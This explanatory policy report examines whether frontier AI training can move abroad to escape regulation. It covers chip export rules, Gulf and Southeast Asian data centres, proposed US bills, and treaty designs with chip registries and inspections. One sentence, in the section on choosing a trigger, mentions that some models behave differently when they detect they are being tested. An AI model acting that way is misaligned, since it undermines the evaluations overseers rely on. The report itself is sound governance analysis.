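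Leicht wants allied democracies to aim instead for a sizeable minority of American developers' compute and business. They could offer government contracts, investment from pension funds and quick permits for power plants. He also suggests exemptions from copyright and data protection law, so that developers could train at least as freely as in the United States. Critics of a race to the bottom fear this kind of regulatory competition, although Leicht's purpose is to make the AI industry less dependent on one government. His plan could also increase oversight in other respects, because a country that hosts a data centre can inspect it, tax it or threaten to shut it down. A company with training sites in two countries may have to satisfy both governments.

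### Gradual growth abroad

A government can also favour the move. On his trip to the Gulf in May 2025, President Trump agreed to supply advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, reported that one deal was for the largest AI campus outside the United States, and that there were fears companies would build there instead of at home. The consultancy SemiAnalysis forecast more than 6 gigawatts of data centre capacity in the Middle East by 2030, and saw cheap energy and capital as the main attractions.

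A data centre that answers users' questions works better near the users, but Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that training depends much less on location. A developer may therefore train in the Gulf simply because it can get power there sooner. The effect on a review triggered by territory would be the same as if the developer had moved to escape it.

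The figures so far do not show a general shift of training abroad. IFP had warned that most training might have to take place elsewhere unless the United States built power plants faster, but the American share of new compute has since risen. American developers have avoided some of the queue for grid connections by installing gas turbines at their sites, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues think American building times would otherwise be closer to Germany's. But large turbines now take two to three years or more to arrive. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, one extra year of delay would drop the United States from second to fifth among ten countries as a place to build. Slow permits and power connections could push more training abroad than safety rules do.

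Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that by 2031 China will own about 15% of the world's compute, Europe 5% and other countries 11%, which leaves about 69% for the United States. Even 11% could be enough for a frontier training run if much of it were in a few very large sites.

War has made the Gulf less attractive for frontier training. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the Middle East. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a prolonged conflict would move the UAE from first to sixth in their ranking. American developers that train models there also remain subject to American law and influence, because they depend on the US government for chips.

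### Data centres in orbit

Several companies want to put data centres in space, where solar power is plentiful and they would not need local permits. The American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100 in November 2025 and used it to train a very small language model. Google plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to operate up to a million data centre satellites. A frontier run needs a huge number of chips that exchange data constantly, so Starcloud's single-chip test is little help in predicting when such training might be practical in orbit.

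Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a satellite stays under the jurisdiction of the country that registers it. Countries must also authorise and continually supervise what their companies do in space. An American company that trained a model in orbit would therefore still be subject to US oversight. American companies also need a US licence for launches they carry out abroad.

The treaty does not require countries to review AI training, however, so the rules would depend on which country registered the satellite. Only a launching state can register a satellite, but the term includes a country that arranges a launch from another country's territory. A company could set itself up in a permissive country and ask that government to register its satellites, much as Planktos considered using a foreign ship for its iron experiment. It would still need chips and a rocket, and for now American companies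 dominate both markets, which gives the US government a say in most such projects.

### What companies did after threatening to leave

In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then a draft. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI has since opened offices in several EU countries and signed the code of practice. It did withdraw ChatGPT from Italy that spring after the data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, but restored the service about four weeks later with new privacy notices and controls. Neither dispute would have required OpenAI to move any training.

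OpenAI gave a similar warning in California in August 2024, when it opposed a state AI safety bill, SB 1047, partly because the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs away. The governor vetoed the bill, so the prediction was never tested. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the company's plan to restructure as a more conventional business. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave. The attorney general accepted a revised plan that October and announced that the company had promised to stay. The possibility of losing a large employer may have helped OpenAI in the negotiations, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the concessions the company made.

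Elon Musk threatened in May 2020 to move Tesla's headquarters out of California because of pandemic restrictions, and in 2021 the company moved them to Texas. Its California factory kept making cars, and in 2023 Tesla opened an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto. A frontier developer could likewise move its headquarters and leave its data centres where they are, but this would do little to avoid a review based on where training takes place.

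The AI start-up Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. The move was fairly easy because Manus built its product on other companies' models and had no large training sites to leave behind. In December, Meta agreed to buy the company. The following month, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese export controls, so the move had not put Manus beyond the Chinese government's reach.

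### Compared with a pathogen laboratory or an embryo clinic

| | Frontier AI training | Risky pathogen research | Embryo editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcest input | Advanced chips in huge numbers | Skilled virologists and a secure laboratory | Someone who can edit embryos reliably |
| Where the facilities are | Mostly the United States, then China | Dozens of countries have BSL-3 laboratories | Many countries have fertility clinics |
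| Cost | Billions of dollars for a large data centre | Often a few million dollars in grants | Perhaps a few thousand dollars for the editing itself |
| Visibility | Satellite images, customs records and power use | Mainly publications and inspections | Very little unless someone talks |
| What can leave afterwards | A file of model weights | A sample or a written method | The parents and child |

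Frontier training is by far the hardest of these to relocate. A virologist can join an existing laboratory abroad, and an embryo-editing company can rent rooms in a clinic, but an AI developer needs equipment that few countries have enough of. Only a few governments' permission therefore matters, at least while chips stay scarce. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* puts the combined American and Chinese share of frontier computing power at 90%, somewhat above Epoch AI's estimate.

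This makes relocation difficult, but it does less to prevent developers in other countries from training models instead. If the United States stopped a training run, Chinese developers could continue with what they already have, though they would be short of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that three of the 60 or so largest sites in the world are Chinese, and none of them would have to move.

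The scarcity of chips is also a barrier only to training frontier models. Developers keep finding ways to get similar performance from smaller models. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model that matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, or weights. A model that only a few companies could train one year may be within reach of many more a few years later. A government that relies on the difficulty of moving data centres therefore has limited time before other countries can train something similar, and has to protect the weights of finished models in the meantime.

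## AI training that already happens across borders

Several Chinese AI companies train models in Southeast Asia while their engineers stay in China. The engineers send training jobs over the internet to data centres with Nvidia chips that the companies cannot freely import. Until November 2026, US export rules restricted shipping these chips to Chinese companies but mostly did not restrict renting them out.

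This is the clearest case so far of jurisdictional arbitrage in AI training, but the companies were getting around a trade control, not a safety review in China. An American official deciding on a chip licence would not have asked whether the training was safe. Training in China was expensive because the country lacked chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, expect Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia to remain far behind the biggest American one until at least 2028.

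### Which companies trained abroad, and how much

People in the data centre industry told the Chinese magazine Caijing that many companies had settled on training models abroad and running them at home. Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026) explains that companies sent training overseas because it needs far more computing power than answering users does.

The best-known example is Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused it of training in Thailand on a cluster of Nvidia GB300s, which are among the most advanced chips available. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers.

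Larger companies rent abroad too. The New York Times reported that another firm had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, the British company Nscale has deals to lease computing power to Chinese customers including ByteDance and Tencent, and Tencent is to use 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia. Most of these accounts rely on unnamed sources, and a company can use rented chips to run models as well as train them.

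ByteDance probably rents more computing power abroad than any other Chinese company. SemiAnalysis has called it Oracle's largest customer. In one rough forecast, the two companies' largest shared cluster, in Southeast Asia, reaches the equivalent of perhaps 250,000 Nvidia B300 chips by summer 2026, while all of China acquires the equivalent of about 320,000 that year. If both figures are about right, that one foreign cluster would give ByteDance computing power equal to most of what China acquires in a year.

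Nobody outside the industry knows how much compute Chinese companies rent remotely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to compute equal to 2.8 million H100s, including what companies rent remotely, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that cloud providers do not publish how much of their capacity Chinese customers use. The largest American providers own about 80% of the advanced AI compute sold since 2022, but this is only an upper limit on what Chinese customers could rent from them, since American developers rent much of it.

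Caijing cites research showing that contracted data centre capacity in Johor rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300. American companies account for part of that growth. *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026) describes American and Chinese technology giants investing billions of dollars in Malaysia.

### What was lawful before November 2026

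The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control agency of the US Commerce Department, decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US export controls therefore did not stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in countries where exporting the chips would have required a licence.

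An ordinary Chinese developer training a commercial model on rented chips was generally within the law. However, a Chinese company could not freely buy the chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, because the rules on acquiring hardware already depended on where a company was headquartered. BIS (2025) also warned in a policy statement that supplying chips for training on behalf of a Chinese company could need a licence if the supplier knew that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Companies on the American blacklist faced further restrictions.

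American officials began to look more closely at Chinese companies renting chips overseas after Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored close to the best closed models. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that BIS was mapping how companies did this legally. The House had already passed a bill 369 to 22 in January that would let BIS control remote access directly, and the bill then went to the Senate.

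### The rule of November 19, 2026

BIS did not wait for the Senate. Its new rule still controls the chip rather than the rental, but now asks who will use the chip after it arrives. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if three things are true:

1. They know that the chip will go into a data centre that supplies computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China.
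2. The data centre supplies such companies with "significant" computing power, which means more than 12 million units of total processing performance.
3. The customer is using the power for something other than a commercial recommender system, such as the software that chooses videos for a social media feed.

Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals the processing performance of roughly 760 H100s. Frontier training uses far more, and Tencent's 6,000 GB300s would exceed the threshold many times over. Operators cannot avoid it by splitting the work between sites that they run as one system, because the rule counts the combined computing power of linked data centres.

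A data centre that bought its chips for other customers also needs a licence if it starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold. Data centres already doing so must obtain one within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or face future export restrictions. BIS will decide applications case by case.

| Where an advanced US chip goes | Before the rule | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre in China | Licence | Licence |
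| A Chinese company's own data centre in Malaysia | Licence | Licence |
| A Malaysian company's data centre that rents to a Chinese developer | Generally no licence | Licence |
| An American company's own data centre in Malaysia, for American customers | No licence | No licence, but the exporter must report the shipment |

The third row combines two changes. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires a licence for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is, because BIS considers the risk of chips being diverted from those countries too high. BIS threatens penalties, such as import restrictions, against governments that tolerate evasion.

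The rule may not settle whether past deployments for Chinese customers were legal. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about them "significant but contestable". BIS is taking comments until January 2027 and could still change the threshold.

### Early effects on Chinese developers

Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects the gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Faisal reports that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027.

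This forecast comes from people inside one company and describes a complete loss of access, but BIS could grant some licences, and Moonshot could find more chips in China. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) repeats a Reuters report that some companies had contacted foreign data centres about reserving capacity ahead of the rule. A reservation is of limited use, though, if the data centre then needs a licence.

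Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, missed its November target for a new flagship model, and the computing restrictions could push the release into 2027. But one of The Business Times' sources blamed the existing delay partly on American companies' improved defences against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. The restrictions and the improved defences took effect at about the same time, so it will be hard to tell how much the restrictions alone slowed Chinese AI. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) attributes a possible lag of up to nine months to both measures and the state of China's own chips.

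The effect on data centres was quicker. On December 1, Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* reported that Nvidia had told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have begun approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. The rule may therefore lead American companies to run more of their work in Southeast Asia.

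### What carries over to safety review

The Chinese case shows that a company can train a competitive model in a country where it has few staff. A safety review limited to training on a country's own territory would have the same gap as the old export rules.

BIS closed much of that gap by basing its rules on where the customer is headquartered and making whoever supplies the chips responsible for compliance. A safety regulator could do the same by requiring review of any large training run by a company based in its country, wherever the run takes place, and forbidding data centres to sell computing power for a run that lacks approval. The ban on sales would work abroad only for a government with influence over the chips, which at present means mainly the United States.

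Developers would have a weaker motive to leave, though. Chinese companies went abroad because they could not get enough chips at home at almost any price. A review would give a developer a comparable reason to go only if it was likely to end in refusal.

An export licence also does not show whether a model is safe. BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing limits on sensitive technology. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar said the rule would help protect America's lead in the AI race. That aim gives the Chinese government no reason to help enforce the rule. A safety rule that applied equally to American companies might get more cooperation, but if Washington enforced it with the same chip controls, Beijing would probably suspect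 the same aim.

### American companies in the Gulf

American companies also have computing power abroad, and the Gulf states want to host much more of it. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had chips in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) equal to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s, or roughly 7,000 H100s. It was using them to run finished models for customers. OpenAI and Oracle are partners in Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 is building. The partners intended to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. No leading American developer is known to have trained a flagship model in the Gulf.

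Chips for the UAE and Saudi Arabia need an American licence, even when an American company will own them. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each, or the equivalent, provided that they met security and reporting requirements. The UAE had earlier promised to align its security rules with American ones and to prevent chips from being diverted. These conditions mainly protect the hardware from theft and unauthorised use, and do not require anyone to assess a model before or during training.

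Neither Gulf government appears to require such an assessment either. Both have published advisory principles for ethical AI, and the guide that Southeast Asian governments adopted together in 2024 is also voluntary. In April 2025, Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would give up some of its authority by letting certain data centres there operate under a foreign country's law.

An American developer that trained in Abu Dhabi would therefore probably face no review of the training by the host government. No US federal law requires such a review either, so the company would not avoid one by training abroad. If Congress passed a law that covered only training on American soil, companies could avoid it by training elsewhere. The US government would then have to decide whether to use its other powers over American companies.

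### Whether Chinese review follows Chinese companies

Whether China's ethics review applies seems to depend more on the institution than on where its computers are. The 2023 measures that tightened review of embryo editing also cover AI and require institutions doing ethically sensitive research to set up a review committee. Some AI systems also need the second review by outside experts, such as algorithms that can sway public opinion and highly autonomous systems that make decisions affecting people's safety. A Beijing company that rents chips in Johor still designs the model and directs the training from Beijing, so it would have trouble arguing that the research takes place in Malaysia.

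However, the measures do not specify how they apply to computing abroad, and the size of a training run does not trigger them. A 2022 policy requires international research projects to pass ethics review in every partner's country, but a company that only rents servers abroad has no research partner there. No Chinese committee is known to have examined a training run because it took place overseas.

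China has more control over models when companies release them. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and many providers must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A company that trains a model abroad must still comply if it offers the model to the public at home. But the rules deal largely with the content a service gives its users, and they don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public.

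### How quickly others could catch up

Even a review that no company could escape would not stop developers elsewhere from building substitute models. One rough measure of how soon they could do so is the gap between closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI found a larger gap in cybersecurity, of six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). The cybersecurity figure is more useful to a government worried about cyberattacks, because a model can do well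 on general tests without being equally good at breaking into computers.

If every American developer stopped, the rest of the world could take longer to reach the same level than the published gap of three to seven months. Developers who are behind learn from those ahead, partly through distillation, and Z.AI's delay suggests that some of them slow down when they lose that help. Moonshot also trained on rented American chips, which the new rule restricts. The published gap compares only models already on the market, so it excludes any stronger ones that closed developers keep internal.

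The estimate could also be too long if only one company stopped. Its closest competitors are other American developers with similar models and plenty of chips, so they would not have several months of catching up to do. The work could then continue at another company without moving to a foreign country, just as Ron Fouchier needed only a different funder to restart his flu experiments in Rotterdam.

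### Anthropic's six-week delay

Something like this happened on a small scale at the end of November 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait at least six weeks, until January, before it began pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei wanted to use the time to improve security and alignment, and said smaller-scale research would continue.

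Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which models how AI might develop, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. By their estimate, about 95% of the delay would be lost.

A simple calculation, which is not the forecasters' model, shows how that could happen. Suppose that Anthropic accounts for a quarter of progress at the frontier, and that a 42-day delay to its main training run slows its progress by only a quarter during that time, because its researchers carry on with smaller experiments. The whole field is then delayed by 42 × ¼ × ¼, or about 2.6 days. If every frontier developer delayed in the same way, the field would be delayed by about ten days.

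Any such estimate depends heavily on those two fractions, and nobody can measure either well. It also assumes that competitors carry on at the same pace, but they might speed up to take advantage, or slow down because a leading company had made waiting more respectable. The number of days lost is also a poor measure of whether the delay was worthwhile, since Anthropic could use six weeks to fix a security weakness that would otherwise have let someone steal the finished model.

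## What an international agreement on AI training would need

When one developer pauses, its competitors can continue, and a country that reviews training on its own has much the same problem. An agreement between countries could reduce it. The members would need a trigger they all measure the same way, control over the scarce inputs, and some means of detecting large undeclared training runs. They would also need to put countries that stay out at a disadvantage.

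### Choosing a trigger

Most rules on frontier AI start from a compute threshold, which is a number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵, and California's 2025 law on frontier models uses 10²⁶. Governments care more about dangerous abilities than about compute. But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) points out that they often learn what a model can do only after the developer has trained or even released it. Before a training run starts, however, the developer knows roughly how much compute it will need. Governments that distrust each other can also agree on a number more easily than on a test of, say, hacking skill.

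Training compute is an imperfect measure of a model's danger, and it becomes less accurate over time. Researchers at Epoch AI and their colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms cut the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. If that continues, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Developers can also improve a small model through distillation, or let a finished model work longer on each question, which adds nothing to its training compute.

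Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that regulators look at the company instead, for example at how much it spends on AI research and development. Such a trigger applies wherever the company trains its models, and it can cover models the company never sells. It works less well for a government laboratory, or for a company that reaches the frontier without spending much.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines compute and financial thresholds. It defines a "large frontier developer" as one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, earned more than $50 million in revenue over three years, and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the same period. The definition would not cover a start-up that had raised billions from investors but had nothing yet to sell, because it would not meet the revenue threshold. According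 to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, another federal draft would have applied a $50 million revenue threshold to every frontier developer, whereas state laws use revenue only to identify large ones.

The July text also lets the regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them. Raising them can keep small developers exempt as compute gets cheaper, but if dangerous abilities also get cheaper to develop, the regulator cannot extend the rules to models below the thresholds that have those abilities.

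A third option is to define the forbidden abilities directly. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September 2026, would prohibit AI systems that surpass human intelligence, MeriTalk reports. Such a rule targets the danger itself, but officials can test a model only once it exists, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. The best arrangement is probably to use compute or spending to decide who must report a planned training run, and tests during and after training to decide what the developer may do next.

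### What the American bills would do about training abroad

Because most leading developers are American, any agreement would depend heavily on US law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Neither these bills nor the Sanders bill has become law.

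| Bill | When it applies | An American company that trains abroad |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Once a company in interstate or foreign commerce has started a run above 10²⁶ operations | Has no exemption for foreign sites |
| MONITOR Act | Before a company releases an advanced model | Needs approval for the release |
| SAFE AI Act | Before a company deploys a model, even internally | Must let government evaluators test the model first |
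| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | When a system has prohibited abilities, and during a pause on advanced development | Risks penalties for circumventing the ban |

Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's licence would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law. The licence works like a market access condition, so it would do little about a model a company trains abroad and keeps for itself. The SAFE AI Act would narrow that gap by requiring tests before internal use. It would also let the government require companies to limit the growth of their models' capabilities or of the inputs to their development. If those inputs included chips rented abroad, a company would gain little by training there. According to the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill also includes civil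 penalties and emergency power to stop a dangerous model. Most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

The Sanders bill has by far the heaviest penalties. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office lists up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies that try to violate or circumvent the bill's prohibitions. Moving a banned project to another country looks like clear circumvention.

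American courts may read these laws more narrowly than their sponsors expect. Courts presume that a federal law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, and the Supreme Court held in 1991 and again in 2010 that a general reference to foreign commerce is not clear enough. A company could therefore argue that the law does not cover a training run in Abu Dhabi, even though the FRONTIER text sets no condition on where training takes place. The company might well lose, because the main duties in that text, such as publishing a safety framework and hiring an auditor, fall on the company and can be carried out at its American headquarters. Congress could settle this by stating that the duties apply wherever the training takes place.

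That sentence would cover American companies that relocate but not a foreign developer with no American business, so the government would still need other countries' help.

### Which countries would have to join

An agreement does not need every country to join, because few can supply what frontier training requires. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the leading AI chips, and two South Korean companies and one American company make most of their specialised memory. Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals and much of the other equipment. Belfield compares this with nuclear technology, where each item on the international export control list for dual-use goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

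The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could keep new leading chips from almost any country. A frontier training run can't move to a country without chips, so an agreement on AI training could be harder to escape than the 2009 tax treaties, which depositors could avoid by moving money to a haven that had not signed.

China is the exception, since it already has many chips and makes its own. The supplier countries can slow its developers but not stop them. The United States and China are therefore probably the smallest group that could restrain frontier training worldwide, with the supplier countries preventing anyone else from catching up quickly.

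Including Taiwan would require an unusual diplomatic arrangement, because Beijing objects to treaties that treat Taiwan as a state. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", and a similar designation might work for an AI training agreement. Taiwan could also apply the agreed export rules under its own law without signing anything.

Countries that mainly host data centres, such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, are less important to an agreement at first. Much of the compute outside the United States and China belongs to American companies or was exported under American licences, so the United States can often attach conditions to the chips even if the host country has not signed.

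### How inspectors could find a large run

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that warns of extinction from AI. It estimates that 16 H100 chips could perform 10²² operations in about a week. The table uses that figure to show roughly how conspicuous training runs of different sizes would be, assuming that the developer wants to finish in four weeks and that each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts.

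| Operations | H100s needed | Power | Average use of about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 4 | 6 kilowatts | 5 American homes |
| 10²⁴ | 400 | 560 kilowatts | 500 homes |
| 10²⁶ | 40,000 | 56 megawatts | 47,000 homes |

A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs a site with large cooling equipment and probably its own substation, which is visible in grid connections and satellite images. A run of 10²⁴ operations could take place in an ordinary commercial building. A developer can make either run less visible by doing it more slowly, or by splitting it between sites if the developer can manage the communication between them.

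Satellites and power meters can show that a data centre exists and is busy, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering users' questions. To find that out, inspectors need access to the site or reports from it. One idea, which Belfield takes from a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, is to send random chips a cryptographic puzzle. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The test doesn't reveal the content of the chip's work to the inspector. Shavit also proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model's weights, so that inspectors could later compare these records with the developer's account of the training and repeat small parts of it.

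These methods would have to work without giving foreign inspectors a copy of the model. They would also have to distinguish training from serving customers, which is harder than it was in 2023. In much of today's training, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed, and those attempts look a lot like ordinary use.

In a chip registry, each chip has a unique number, owners report when they sell or move it, and auditors check a random sample. The sample can be small. If 1% of the registered chips are missing, auditors who check 300 have a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, of finding at least one gap. If only 0.1% are missing, they need to check about 3,000 for the same probability. Detecting such a small gap would be worthwhile, because a thousandth of the world's compute is equal to about 17,000 H100s, which could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about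 nine weeks.

Inspecting a sample of registered chips would not find chips that never entered the registry, such as those already smuggled into China. Old chips wear out and become outdated, so a registry that started now would cover a growing share of the world's compute, but it would be weakest in its first few years.

Arms control has run into the same difficulty. Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq worked on a bomb at undeclared sites and in undeclared buildings at a site they visited. The agency later gained wider powers to look for undeclared work, but only in countries that agreed to them. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons provided for no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. Defectors revealed much of what outsiders eventually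 learned about that programme. An AI agreement would probably also depend on insiders, and members would have to protect employees who reported a hidden training run.

### Making it costly to stay out

Members can refuse to sell chips to outsiders or refuse to buy from them. Withholding chips has the advantage of working before any training takes place. It doesn't disable the chips a country already has, but they quickly become less important. If the world's computing power continues to grow 2.5-fold a year, the share held by a country that gets no new chips falls to 40% of its original level after one year and 16% after two.

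The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a US bill from March 2026, would stop the construction of new data centres in the United States until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. That alone would push construction abroad, so the bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections. Companies would then have far fewer places to build, even without a treaty.

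Trade pressure can work even when the body that applies it has no power to punish anyone. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls, and listed countries usually want to get off it. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that a listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of its GDP, mainly because banks and investors become more cautious.

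### Certifying countries rather than companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed using trade restrictions to press countries to regulate AI. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries that enforced them. Each country would license and supervise its own developers, so the organization would not need to inspect companies. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country. They could also ban exports of AI chips to such countries, and a country might have to adopt both bans to be certified.

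The proposal borrows from aviation, shipping and finance. In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization audits countries' safety oversight, and national regulators can act on their own findings. The United States downgraded its rating of Mexico's aviation regulator in May 2021. Mexican airlines could keep their existing American routes but not add new ones until Mexico strengthened its aviation law and regained the top rating in September 2023. In shipping, owners can avoid strict oversight by registering vessels in countries that supervise them lightly, so ports inspect foreign ships themselves rather than trusting the country of registration.

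Trager's proposal to certify countries would deal well with relocation if it covered every country with enough chips for frontier training, because a developer that moved would face a similar review wherever it went. Governments would also find it easier to accept than an international inspectorate, since each would still regulate the developers in its own country.

The certification scheme's weakest premise is that members could and would enforce the import ban. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to help design a car part. The ban also has to be credible against a major economy. The countries on FATF's blacklist in recent years have been Iran, Myanmar and North Korea, which most members can do without as trading partners, but few governments would stop importing goods from China or the United States over a failed audit. The scheme also covers only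 civilian AI, so it wouldn't restrict what a military laboratory could train.

### An agency backed by control of chips

Belfield's proposal puts more weight on hardware. Governments would start with domestic rules requiring developers to give notice of frontier training runs. Later they would require a risk assessment, and eventually perhaps approval before a run, as regulators already do for rocket launches. Data centres would report how their chips were used. Each country's rules would cover training on its territory and training by companies headquartered there, so a company could not avoid them by renting chips abroad.

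An International AI Agency would then harmonise and check these national systems. Like the IAEA, it would help countries benefit from the technology and make sure they followed the safeguards. A Secure Chips Agreement would penalise non-compliance by allowing only countries that followed the safeguards to import the most advanced chips. It would start with a registry and a unique number for each chip, add random audits, and later use features built into the chips.

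This resembles the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and gain access to civilian nuclear technology. It offers a reward as well as a threat. Governments would have the same reason to follow AI safeguards that drug companies have to follow good clinical practice, which is access to something valuable.

Belfield acknowledges that most of this depends on the assumption that better models will continue to require more compute. He accepts that the case for these institutions would be much weaker if that stopped being true, or if developers learned to train across many small sites. A second problem, which seems at least as serious, is that denying chip imports penalizes only countries that import chips. The United States designs most of the chips and has far more of them than anyone else, and China is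 building its own industry, so the agreement would be least able to discipline the two countries where most frontier training takes place.

Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to build. He hoped the agency would grow out of a network of government AI safety institutes. That network still exists, but it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and has no power to inspect anyone.

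### A ban on large training runs

Scher and colleagues think supervising large runs is not enough. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, aims to stop anyone from creating superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities) until it can be done safely. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drew on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention for a similar moratorium.

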